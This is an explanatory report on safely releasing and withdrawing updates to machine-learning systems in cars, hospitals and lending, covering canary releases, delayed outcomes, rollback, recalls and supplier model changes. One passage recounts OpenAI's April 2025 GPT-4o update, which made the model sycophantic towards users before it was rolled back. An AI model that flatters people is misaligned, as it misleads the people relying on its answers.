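Stopping a release should be easier than continuing it. A safety engineer on duty, a hospital's clinical lead or a remote operator should each be able to halt it immediately, without proving that the update caused the problem. Only the group that approved the release should be able to restart it. A mistaken halt usually delays the release by a few days, though the delay does more harm if the update fixes a known hazard. The maker should also automate some stops, and the person responsible for the launch date should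 not be able to override them alone. OpenAI completed its rollout of the sycophantic GPT-4o update despite some testers' doubts.

One experiment suggests that the drawbacks of a canary release can outweigh its benefits. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) note that canary releases of learned models have had little formal study. They simulated a system on 13 data streams in which every retrained model had to pass a two-stage canary. When the penalty for retraining was low, removing the canary improved the overall score on 11 of the 13 streams. The score counted correct predictions and subtracted penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks, and it treated every wrong prediction as equally bad. That may be fair for a shop that recommends products, but the result is a poor guide for hospitals, where one missed tumour can outweigh many needless warnings.

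Makers also have to consider the combined risk of a series of updates. If each release has a 2% chance of being worse than the last, a maker that releases monthly has a 22% chance of at least one bad release in a year, and one that releases quarterly has an 8% chance. *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem, in which the maker has one safety budget for the whole series and chooses which updates to make within it. In experiments that included data from a large stroke trial, its schedules did better than updating at regular intervals with the same estimated budget.

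### When outcomes arrive late

Label delay, the wait to find out whether a model's prediction was correct, limits how quickly a maker can widen a release. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), banks can learn about most card fraud within days, while insurance claims take months to years and some clinical outcomes take years. A lender that waited 18 months for defaults at each of three steps would need four and a half years to complete a release, and the model would be out of date before then.

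Sadeghian and colleagues handle the delay by separating input checks from accuracy checks. Input checks, such as whether a data feed has broken, run immediately. Accuracy checks always lag because they use only cases whose outcomes are known. A dashboard that mixes the two can make a new version look healthy when the maker knows only that its inputs are arriving.

To avoid waiting for final outcomes, makers use substitute measures. A lender can count payments missed in the first three months, and a hospital can check whether a second radiologist agrees with the model. Using these measures can be better than relying on a few final outcomes. In one simulation in *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026), decisions based only on known outcomes had a relative regret (a measure of the loss from choosing badly) of 77%, compared with 35% for decisions based on a simple substitute.

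But a launch rule based on a substitute measure can also lead a team to release the wrong version. The same paper simulates a case in which the update raises the substitute measure, higher values of that measure go with worse outcomes, and the update also has a separate effect on the outcome that the substitute cannot detect. In an invented lending example, a new model favours applicants with cash in the bank but heavy debts. Missed payments in the first three months fall from 2.0% to 1.5% because these borrowers can afford the first instalments, but defaults within 18 months rise from 6% to 8%.

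Another approach estimates accuracy from the model's own confidence. If a model is 90% confident about each of 100 cases, the estimate is about 90 correct answers. The monitoring company NannyML offers an open-source tool for this. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* warns that such estimates usually become too optimistic when the relationship between inputs and outcomes changes. They are also risky for comparing versions, since a new version that is merely more confident will look more accurate.

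In medicine, the model can influence the evidence the hospital uses to judge it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes a system in which a language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with an imaging model's predictions. Staff can then inspect the disagreements. This provides labels quickly, but the language model can misread a report. The radiologist may also have seen the imaging model's answer before writing the report, and then their agreement is only weak evidence that the model was right.

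A randomised control group solves part of this problem. If the two groups of patients are alike, a version that misses more tumours should lead to fewer confirmed cancers per 1,000 people, whatever the radiologists wrote. But the trial would again need to be large. Detecting a fall from 5.0 to 4.5 confirmed cancers per 1,000 would take more than 230,000 people in each group, with the same error rates as before.

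### Upstart's tighter lending in 2025

Upstart, an American company whose AI models assess borrowers for banks and investors, launched a new version, Model 22, in early May 2025. Its conversion rate, roughly the share of loan enquiries that end in a loan, rose from 19% in the first quarter to 24% in the second. Dave Girouard, then chief executive, attributed most of the increase to Model 22, according to remarks quoted in a shareholder's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026).

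In the third quarter the rate fell from 23.9% to 20.6%. In Upstart's *UPST Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Girouard said the company's models had responded to signs of economic risk in July and August by approving fewer people and charging higher interest. He said the system was behaving as designed but was "maybe overreacting". Paul Gu, the chief technology officer, attributed part of the reaction to sampling error, because Upstart's borrowers are a small sample of the economy. Gu expected a new calibration method to halve the unwanted monthly swings.

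This supports the claim that Upstart's models tightened lending more than the company wanted, but not that the update to Model 22 was the cause. The executives were explaining how the models responded to the economy, not how Model 22 differed from the version before it. The shareholder alleges that Model 22 itself "frequently overreacted", but the previous version might have tightened just as much. A lender can find out whether an update caused such a change by keeping a small random group of applicants on the old version, so that both versions face the same economic signals.

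A short canary can also end too early to catch a problem. A trial in May and June would have covered the weeks when conversion was rising and ended before the signals that caused the trouble appeared.

Conversion rate is a doubtful measure of a credit model, because a more accurate model can raise it by finding more sound borrowers or lower it by refusing more risky ones. In 2025 Upstart credited model improvements with raising its rate, but its quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), partly attributes a later fall to a more accurate underwriting model. The company also changed its definition of the rate in late 2025, which lowered the figure for the second quarter of that year from 23.9% to 21.0%, and it plans to stop reporting the rate in 2027. A lender that compares model versions across such a change has to recalculate the old figures first.

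Repayment is the better measure, but it is slow to observe. In the filing, Upstart still describes loans made between April 2023 and March 2024 as "forecasted to underperform" their targets, more than two years after the last of them was made. The company also acknowledges that errors in its models may go undetected before deployment.

### Monitoring after the release has widened

Many faults appear only in conditions that don't occur in the first weeks after a release. A driving update released in July will be used in little snow and around few school buses. A hospital model released in spring may not be used in a flu season for six months, and a credit model may go years without a recession. Before the release, the maker should list the conditions that matter, then record when the new version is first used in each one. Until then, the maker can test the missing conditions with stored data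 or simulation, or restrict the new version's use in them.

A small control group is useful even after the rest of the cars have been updated. If 5% of cars stay on the old version through the first winter and both groups slide at junctions, the snow is probably to blame, but if only the updated cars slide, the update is probably the cause. Running two versions costs money, and the maker shouldn't do it if the old version has a known safety fault.

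Every output needs a record of the version that produced it, including the settings and the software that prepared the input. The maker has to store this when the output is produced, because a complaint about a loan refused in the first week of a release may arrive three months later, when the lender has moved on to another version. The record should also include the site and whether a person overrode the output.

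With good records, the maker can investigate an incident by running the same input through both versions. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) includes this in its canary stage, which caps the new version's share of traffic and keeps enough information to replay any flagged request on a reference version. If only the new version makes the mistake, the maker has found a negative flip and can search for similar cases. The usual limits of replay apply to cars.

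### Whether the first group should know

People in the first group face a risk that others avoid for now, and there is a good case for telling them. They have an interest in knowing who makes decisions about them and how. Some can also protect themselves. A driver can watch new software more closely, and a radiologist can double-check its findings. That extra care can also hide faults, so the maker should give the control group similar reminders to stay alert.

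One argument against requiring everyone's consent is that a canary release exposes fewer people to a bad update than the usual alternative, which is to give everyone the new version at once, often without asking anybody. Letting people opt out could also make the results less reliable, because those who stayed in might differ from the rest. With robotaxis, asking every pedestrian a car might pass is impossible.

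Many people object more to experiments than to untested changes. In 2019 the bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues reported 16 studies, with 5,873 participants, in which people often disapproved of a randomised comparison between two policies even when they thought it acceptable to impose either one on everyone. A maker that doesn't disclose its staged releases may avoid such objections for a while, but is likely to face stronger ones if something goes wrong.

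In the United States, research on patients generally requires consent unless an ethics board waives it. These rules may apply to a staged update if the hospital designs the release to produce general knowledge, but may not if the hospital is only managing its own service. A hospital using a device that still needs FDA authorisation must meet further requirements. Hospitals should ask their ethics board which rules apply before the release, because calling it a canary release does not determine this.

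The control group's interests also matter. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* notes that ethical and clinical concerns can rule out leaving some patients untreated for comparison. Keeping patients on the old version is easier to justify, since they get the care that everyone received until recently. It becomes hard to defend once evidence shows the new version finds more disease, so the plan should specify when the control group will get the update.

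For most updates, the maker can reasonably disclose that it releases in stages, show professionals which version they are using, and let people choose where that is practical, as it is for owners of private cars. Individual consent makes more sense when an update could substantially change someone's treatment. Where people can't choose, someone independent of the maker should review the plan. The maker should also vary which hospital or district goes first, so the same people do not bear the risk every time. It should avoid starting with people who are unlikely to complain, because this is unfair and their silence could make a bad version look safe.

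## Rolling back, fixing forward or restricting use

A maker that finds a regression after release can return to the old version, release a repair, prevent use of the new version in the conditions where it fails, or switch the system off. Before choosing, it should stop the update from reaching anyone else, which it can do without knowing the cause. The choice depends mainly on how soon each response would end the harm and whether the old version is safer.

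### Returning to the old version

Rollback is often the fastest remedy because the maker only has to know that the old version doesn't have the fault, and doesn't have to understand the fault itself.

Suppose a fleet of robotaxis starts mishandling six emergency scenes per week after an update. If the cars stay on the new version during a ten-day repair, they will fail about nine more times. If the company restores the old version within a day, and that version has a different fault that appears twice a week, the cars will fail three or four times over the same ten days. Rollback would still be the wrong choice if the old fault were much more dangerous than the new one.

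The maker has to prepare for a rollback before the release. It needs a complete copy of the old version, including the thresholds, the settings and the code that prepares the inputs. The weights alone are not enough, because the same weights in the Toronto kidney model gave useful results on JPEG images and useless ones on PNGs. The old version also has to run on current equipment, and an operating-system upgrade can break software that worked three months ago.

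Data formats are easy to forget when planning a rollback. Say a lender's old model reads yearly income from a database field, and the new version stores monthly income there. After a rollback, the old model will read £3,000 a month as £3,000 a year and turn down almost everyone. The lender can avoid this by storing monthly income in a separate field and still filling in the old one until it is sure it won't roll back.

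Someone must also have the authority to act at once. OpenAI recognised its sycophancy problem on a Sunday, so a maker needs a named person on duty at weekends who can make the decision, and a deputy. Agreeing the rollback triggers in writing beforehand spares that person an argument about whether the evidence is strong enough. For example, a hospital could agree to return to the old version if more than 1% of outputs fail for an hour, or if reviewers confirm two missed tumours that the old version would have caught.

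UN Regulation 156 requires a car to restore its old software or enter a safe state only if an update fails to install, so a car maker that wants to reverse a correctly installed update has to build that ability itself.

Rollback is the wrong choice when the update did not cause the problem, as with drift, or when the old version can't process the current data. It also doesn't undo past decisions. A hospital that restores its old model still has to find the patients whose scans the faulty version misread.

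### Tesla's withdrawal of version 10.3

Late on Saturday 23 October 2021, Tesla sent a limited group of owners version 10.3 of its "Full Self-Driving" beta, a driver-assistance system that needs a supervising driver. By the next morning, some owners had reported false collision warnings and automatic braking for no reason, which can lead to a rear-end crash.

Tesla responded within hours, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021). It cancelled the update on cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it disabled the warnings and automatic emergency braking, returned the software to the nearest available version, or did both. The filing gives no separate count of cars whose software was rolled back, but NHTSA wrote in a summary quoted by Claims Journal (2021) that Tesla had "uninstalled FSD 10.3".

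By Sunday evening, Tesla's engineers could reproduce the fault at will. It began when a car woke from a parked mode in which one of two chips sleeps to save power. The chips then failed to communicate properly, and the neural networks that process video ran less consistently. As a result, the software could miscalculate the speed of a nearby vehicle and brake for it. The engineers tested a repair overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, turning the warnings and braking back on in each car that installed it. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to file a recall.

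The recall covered 11,728 cars. Tesla had received 39 reports from owners, about one for every 300 cars, and knew of no crashes or injuries. All but 17 of the cars had the repair by 29 October, and the rest had it by 12 November.

This withdrawal was easier than most because the update had gone to a small group, Tesla could look up which cars had it (although it later raised its count by 24), and drivers could hardly miss the fault. If a version had braked slightly too late for cyclists, it might have produced no complaints within a day, and Tesla would have had no reason to withdraw it.

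Disabling the emergency braking also created a risk, because those cars would not have braked by themselves in a real emergency. Tesla could accept this for a day because a human was driving. The operator of a driverless car would have had to take it off the road, because nobody could take over the braking.

### How Knight Capital's rollback spread the fault

On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital tried to fix a faulty release by removing the new code, and the fault spread to more of its servers. Knight's trading software contained no learned model, but a company updating one could make the same mistakes in releasing and withdrawing code.

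The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reports that Knight wrote new code for its order router to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The router splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To switch on the new code, Knight reused a flag (a marker on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg.

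Power Peg had become dangerous. It used to count the shares traded and stop when it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg.

Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The gradual installation gave little of the protection of a canary release, because no orders used the new code until the exchange's programme began on 1 August.

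When the market opened that day, seven servers handled the orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's order. Staff looking for the cause removed the new code from the seven working servers. Orders with the flag kept arriving, and those servers started Power Peg too.

In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router kept running.

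The old code was harmless only while no order carried the flag. To roll back safely, Knight would have had to stop the flagged orders as well as remove the new code. A hospital could make a similar mistake by restoring an old model while its scanners still send images in a format introduced for the new one.

Knight's staff also acted on the wrong diagnosis. They removed the newest code, which is a reasonable first guess in most incidents, but the problem came from a server that had never received it. A list of what was installed on each server could have shown them that this one was different.

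Knight's staff had an earlier chance to find the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent them 97 automatic e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Knight should have disconnected the router but had no procedure for deciding when to do so. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the incident.

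### Releasing a repair

Fixing forward is the better choice when the maker understands the fault and rolling back is impossible or would be more dangerous. According to NHTSA, Waymo responded to its school-bus fault by sending newer software to every affected car.

To fix forward quickly, the maker needs a way to reproduce the fault and a shortened release process agreed beforehand. A repair is also an update and can break something else, so even an urgent one should pass the fixed set of must-pass cases and go to a small group before wider release.

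Faults in ordinary code are usually quicker to repair than faults in a learned model. Tesla could correct a communication fault between two chips in a day. If a retrained model starts to miss a certain kind of tumour, the maker has to train it again, because no single line of code is at fault, and then check all the other cases for new errors. In US medicine the repair may also need a new FDA submission, which can take months.

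Fixing forward is the wrong choice if the maker has not found the cause, or if people would face serious harm while waiting for the repair. Many makers can roll back first and then release the repair in stages.

### Restricting where the system operates

An operating restriction can take effect within hours and leave most of the service running. Waymo used restrictions in two recalls in spring 2026. It did not attribute the fault to a particular update in either filing, so it may not have had an earlier version without the fault.

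On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) places the flooding in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo applied new limits to all 3,791 affected vehicles the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads that were likely to flood. Four days later, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall.

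Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy when it filed in May. In its letter to the company, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA recorded the limits as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one. A restriction can therefore protect people before a recall begins, but the maker must still develop a permanent repair and report it to the regulator.

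The other recall concerned freeway construction zones, and the problem came back after Waymo lifted its restrictions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers events up to July, when the recall included 3,871 vehicles.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered planned construction zones | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how it handled closures |
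| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day |
| June | Waymo's Safety Board decided on a recall on 8 June | New software from 16 June, freeway trips from 25 June, all driverless cars updated by 29 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes | Software update on 6 November |
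| 9 November | Three cars entered a coned-off closure | California barred Waymo from freeways from 11 November |

The June software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. These changes did not solve the problem. The update of 6 November was meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the later recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days after that update, the next three cars drove into a closure.

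California's Department of Motor Vehicles then called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard". *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED) reports that the department also considered an incident in which a Waymo car seemed to try to get round a police traffic break, and that its order will stand until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Waymo also restricted freeway trips in its other markets, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). On 19 November the company filed a new recall for closed lanes, which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo had no software remedy by the end of the month. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries in the autumn incidents.

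The restrictions seem to have worked, since every incident in the table happened while the cars were allowed on the freeways concerned. The weak point was the decision to lift them. If the cars had been entering one in every 1,000 closures they met, then by the rule of three they would have to handle 3,000 closures without a mistake to show, with 95% confidence, that the new software had lowered the rate at all. Waymo resumed freeway trips nine days after it began installing the June software, so it probably had to rely largely on simulation and supervised driving. A maker should write down the evidence it needs for lifting a restriction when it imposes one, before the pressure to resume service builds.

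A restriction also works only if something can reliably detect the forbidden condition. Waymo could not tell its cars to avoid construction zones, because failing to recognise those zones was part of the fault. It had to exclude freeways instead, which are on the map. A hospital's instruction to staff not to use a model on a certain kind of patient will fail in the same way if nothing in the software identifies those patients.

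For a hospital, the best restriction may be a partial rollback. In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the old version read 900 correctly and the new one 920, but the new version was much worse on the 100 scans from an older type of scanner. If the hospital sends those 100 scans to the old version, which reads 90 correctly, and the other 900 to the new one, which reads 855 correctly, the total is 945. That is more than either version reads correctly alone, but the hospital must be able to maintain both versions, and every scan must carry the right scanner label.

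Restricting use is the wrong choice when the fault can appear anywhere, or when the restriction moves the danger elsewhere. Cars that can't use freeways will drive more miles on city streets, where they meet more pedestrians.

### Switching the system off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital turned off the alerts from a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model came from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. Three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses had complained of too many alerts. According to DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts*, the university's committee for clinical AI made the decision, so the hospital already had a body with the authority to act.

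*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later measured the surge in alerts at Michigan and three other health systems. It compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned operations. Daily alerts still rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, and the share of patients who set one off rose from 9% to 21%.

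This was drift, not a regression, so going back to an earlier version would probably not have helped. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. Some of the alerts may have been correct, since the patients who remained were sicker, but even correct alerts can overwhelm a ward that is short of nurses.

Wong and colleagues do not describe what Michigan's clinicians used in place of the alerts. The clinicians would still have had their own examinations and laboratory tests. Older warning systems used simple rules, such as one that combines temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. That rule would have been a poor substitute in those weeks, because COVID-19 also causes fever and fast breathing. A hospital should therefore check that its fallback works under the conditions that led it to switch off the model.

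Turning off the alerts may have done patients little harm. In a separate Michigan study of almost 40,000 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, which DHInsights also describes, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and rarely found one that staff had not already noticed. Switching off a model that finds many cases that staff miss would be much riskier.

Other systems are harder to do without. Suppose a lender receives 2,000 applications a day and has 20 people who can each assess 15 a day. Without its model, it can decide only 300 and falls 1,700 behind every day, so it needs a simpler scoring rule in reserve. A robotaxi can't just stop in a fast lane, so its operator needs a tested way to bring it to a safe place. Switching a system off is the wrong choice if the fallback would do more harm than the faulty version, or if staff have forgotten how to work without the system.

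### Legal limits on going back

An old version may contain a defect that a later one repaired. If Waymo returned to its May 2026 software, it would undo the construction-zone improvements it made as a recall remedy. Tesla stated in its 2021 recall that every later release would include the repair. A maker should mark each stored version with its known defects and recalls, so that nobody restores a banned one in an emergency.

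In medicine, the old version may also lack authorisation for the way a hospital now uses it. Say the FDA authorised version 1 for one brand of scanner, and the maker added a second brand in version 2 under its change plan. A hospital that has since bought the second brand can't simply return to version 1. The FDA asks makers whether their plans include criteria for rolling back, and a maker that includes tested rollback steps in its plan resolves much of this problem in advance.

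A medical device maker may have to report a rollback to the FDA. The eCFR's *§ 806.10 Reports of corrections and removals* requires a manufacturer or importer to tell the agency when it corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, or to remedy a violation of the law that may pose such a risk. A correction includes modifying a device where it is, so the rule covers software changes sent remotely. The company must report within ten working days of starting the correction or removal. The report must include the events that led to the action, any injuries, the number of devices, who received them, and copies of what the company told customers.

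A maker that restores the old version because the new one misses tumours will almost certainly have to report the change, but probably won't have to if the reason is that users disliked a new menu. The eCFR's *§ 806.1 Scope* exempts changes that improve performance or quality without reducing a health risk or remedying a violation. A maker that doesn't report must still record the correction and its reasons for not reporting, have a designated person review them, and keep the record for two years beyond the device's expected life.

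A repair with the same purpose must also be reported, so a maker cannot avoid the paperwork by fixing forward. It also has no reason to delay a rollback, because the report comes afterwards and is not an admission that the device hurt anyone. Manufacturers and importers must file the report, but a hospital that switches off a model on its own initiative should tell the maker, which may otherwise never learn that other hospitals need a correction.

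A US lender that restores an old credit model also has to restore the list of rejection reasons that goes with it.

### Whether updates cause recalls of medical AI

Recall studies show that some AI devices need correcting soon after reaching the market, but provide much less evidence about updates. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), a research letter, covers 950 devices that the FDA authorised up to November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. These figures come from the American Hospital Association's summary, *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The 182 events may not be 182 separate faults, because one fault can lead to several recall numbers and one recall can cover several devices.

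The most common causes were errors in diagnosis or measurement, followed by functions that were slow or stopped working. Either problem could come from a bad update or from a fault present at launch. The early timing doesn't show which, since a maker may release several updates in a device's first year. The study also left out software updates not labelled as recalls, so it would miss a regression that a maker fixed in one of those updates.

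Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices had been recalled, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. They tested whether devices with certain characteristics, such as missing information about clinical studies, were recalled sooner. Devices missing this information had an estimated 39% higher rate of recall, but this was uncertain, with a plausible range from 16% lower to three and a half times as high. The characteristics they reported did not include updates.

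*Regulatory insights from 27 years of artificial intelligence* provides the most direct evidence. It attributes a substantial part of AI device recalls to software changes, including changes in design and control, so updates probably cause some recalls. But software changes include new screen layouts as well as retrained models, so the finding does not show what share of recalls is due to behavioural regressions. To measure that, the FDA would need each recall notice to state which version introduced the fault and whether the previous version also had it.

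### Choosing a response

The table assumes that the maker has already stopped the update from spreading.

| What the team knows | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The update caused the fault, and the old version is tested, lawful and compatible with current data | Roll back | Repair the new version and release it again in stages |
| The update caused the fault, but the old version has a recalled defect or can't read current data | Restrict use, or switch off if the harm is serious | Release a repair |
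| The fault appears only in conditions that the system or its operator can reliably identify | Restrict use, or send those cases to the old version | Lift the restriction only after meeting the written test |
| The cause is unknown and serious harm is continuing | Switch off and use the fallback | Check what is installed on every machine before changing anything |
| Both versions fail because conditions have changed | Restrict use or switch off | Retrain, then compare the versions again |
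| The cause is known, the harm is minor and a tested repair is nearly ready | Warn users and leave the new version running | Release the repair to a small group first |

If the team can't agree on which row applies, the decision-maker should treat the cause as unknown, because an unnecessary day on the fallback usually does less harm than a change based on a wrong diagnosis.

### Rehearsing the response

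A maker should rehearse rolling back before each major release and after any change to its data formats. It can do this on spare machines, a few parked cars or a copy of the hospital system, so that no patient or customer depends on the result.

1. Choose a realistic fault, such as a model that has stopped flagging one kind of tumour, and don't tell the people on duty what it is.
2. Contact the decision-maker at an inconvenient time, such as a Sunday morning, and record how long it takes to get a decision. Repeat this with the deputy.
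3. Stop the release and confirm that machines waiting to install the update no longer will.
4. Restore the old version and give it current data, including records that the new version has written. Knight's rollback would have failed at this step if the test had included flagged orders.
5. Run a fixed set of cases and compare the outputs with those the old version gave before the update. For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, they should match exactly.
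6. Have a second person check the version on every machine, including any that were offline.
7. Switch the system off completely and work with the fallback for long enough to find out whether staff can cope, such as a full shift.
8. Draft the message to users and the report to the regulator, using only the records that would be available on the day.
9. Install the new version again, because the return journey can fail too.

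The team should then add up the times. If it takes six hours from the first warning until the old version is working again, and the model reads 200 scans a day at an even rate, about 50 more patients will get a result from the faulty version. If that is too many, the maker can shorten the process, start with a smaller group, or roll back on weaker evidence.

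## Updates pushed by an outside supplier

Many organisations don't control the models their products depend on. A hospital may use an outside company's language model to draft discharge letters, a bank may use one to sort complaints, and a carmaker may buy the software that recognises pedestrians. When the supplier changes the model, the customer's product changes too, sometimes without the customer knowing. The customer is usually still responsible for the result. In the United States, for example, a carmaker is responsible for a safety defect in its vehicles even if a supplier made the faulty part.

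A carmaker has more control over updates than a hospital or bank, because the software runs in its cars and it can usually decide when to install a new version. A hospital or bank that sends requests to a model on the supplier's computers has no copy of its own to go back to.

### Fixing the version

The customer's first control is to request a specific version by name. However, some names are aliases, which the supplier can switch to a different model. When Google Cloud releases a new stable Gemini model, its auto-updated alias switches to that model, so an application can change without any edit to its code. An alias can also look like a fixed name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" always refers to the same model.

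A model's output can change even when its name stays fixed. Anthropic keeps the weights under that name constant but may change the software that routes requests, screens them for safety or picks each word from the model's probabilities. A stricter safety screen could start blocking a hospital's notes about overdoses even though the model itself hadn't changed.

In August and September 2025, faults in this surrounding software lowered the quality of Claude's answers for weeks. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them:

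- From 5 August, Anthropic sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how it spread work across servers made this far more common. In the worst hour, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers.
- On 25 August, Anthropic installed a faulty setting on some servers, and the model began to produce very unlikely characters now and then. Some people who asked a question in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer.
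- In the same week, Anthropic rewrote the code that picks words and removed a workaround from December 2024 that it thought it no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a fault in a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a chip), which could now make the likeliest word disappear from consideration.

Anthropic tested its changes and released them to canary groups first. But its evaluations were too noisy to tell a working system from a broken one, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Without a measurement that could detect the faults, the canary releases couldn't reveal them. The symptoms also differed between types of hardware, so complaints looked random, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's change. It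 has since built more sensitive evaluations and decided to run quality tests continuously on live systems.

### Testing every version privately

The second control is a private regression suite, a set of test cases with agreed answers that the customer writes and runs on each new version before switching. The cases should stay out of the supplier's training data, because a model that has trained on them will look better than it is. They should also be stored on the customer's own systems, because a supplier can shut down a hosted tool. OpenAI, for example, made its hosted evaluation tool read-only in 2026, with a shutdown date of 30 November.

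The sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 illustrates why a customer can't rely on the supplier's tests. OpenAI trains such models partly by scoring their answers, and this update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a fuller account on 2 May, it added that the new score and several other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

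The tests on stored data and the small user trial had looked good, but some expert testers felt that something was off. Nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users, so managers had to weigh the good results against a few experts' unease. They went by the results and launched the update, a decision the company later called "the wrong call".

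The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day, which left little time to learn between steps. After the rollback, the company added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even without exact measurements. It also planned an optional early trial for some updates and promised to announce even subtle updates. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected people to notice little difference.

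The update went to ChatGPT, so a company that used a dated GPT-4o version through OpenAI's programming interface (API) would have avoided it, but a hospital whose staff used ChatGPT would have received it without warning.

Anthropic published a similar account in April 2026. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding assistant to three changes in the product around the model.

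| Change in 2026 | What went wrong | Why checks missed it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March: less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | Users found the assistant less intelligent; reversed on 7 April | Tests showed only a slight loss, which Anthropic accepted |
| 26 March: deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour | The program went on deleting it at every turn, so the assistant became forgetful; fixed on 10 April | The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it |
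| 16 April: an instruction to write less | Coding quality fell; reversed on 20 April | Weeks of testing found no regression, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop |

Anthropic responded with broader tests for every change to the assistant's instructions. It also promised a waiting period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the assistant less capable.

ChatGPT and Claude are general-purpose services, and neither company measured any harm to patients or borrowers. Some of the faults, such as flattery and unexpected Thai text, can't occur in a credit score. But a supplier in any field tests for the average user, and a drop in performance too small to concern the supplier may fall mostly on one customer's task. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise drug allergies therefore needs a test suite with many drug allergy cases.

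The customer also needs to run the suite more than once. At a rate of 0.8%, Anthropic's routing fault would have affected about four requests in a suite of 500 separate requests, and not every misrouted answer would have been visibly wrong. In the worst hour, it would have affected about 80. A small daily run, as well as a full one before each switch, would give the customer a chance of noticing such a change. Repeated runs matter more now because Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists "temperature", a setting that let customers reduce random variation, among those removed from the October 2026 version of its API.

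### Notice periods and retirement dates

Suppliers eventually switch off old versions, so customers need to know how much warning they will get. The public policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft differ a good deal, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets other terms for models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since 7 September 2026.

| Supplier | Usual minimum notice | What happens on the date |
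|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months; three for specialised versions; as little as two weeks for previews | Requests fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Requests fail |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Standard services move to a replacement unless the customer has opted out, in which case they stop |
| AWS | Six months for most models, 45 days for others | Requests fail |

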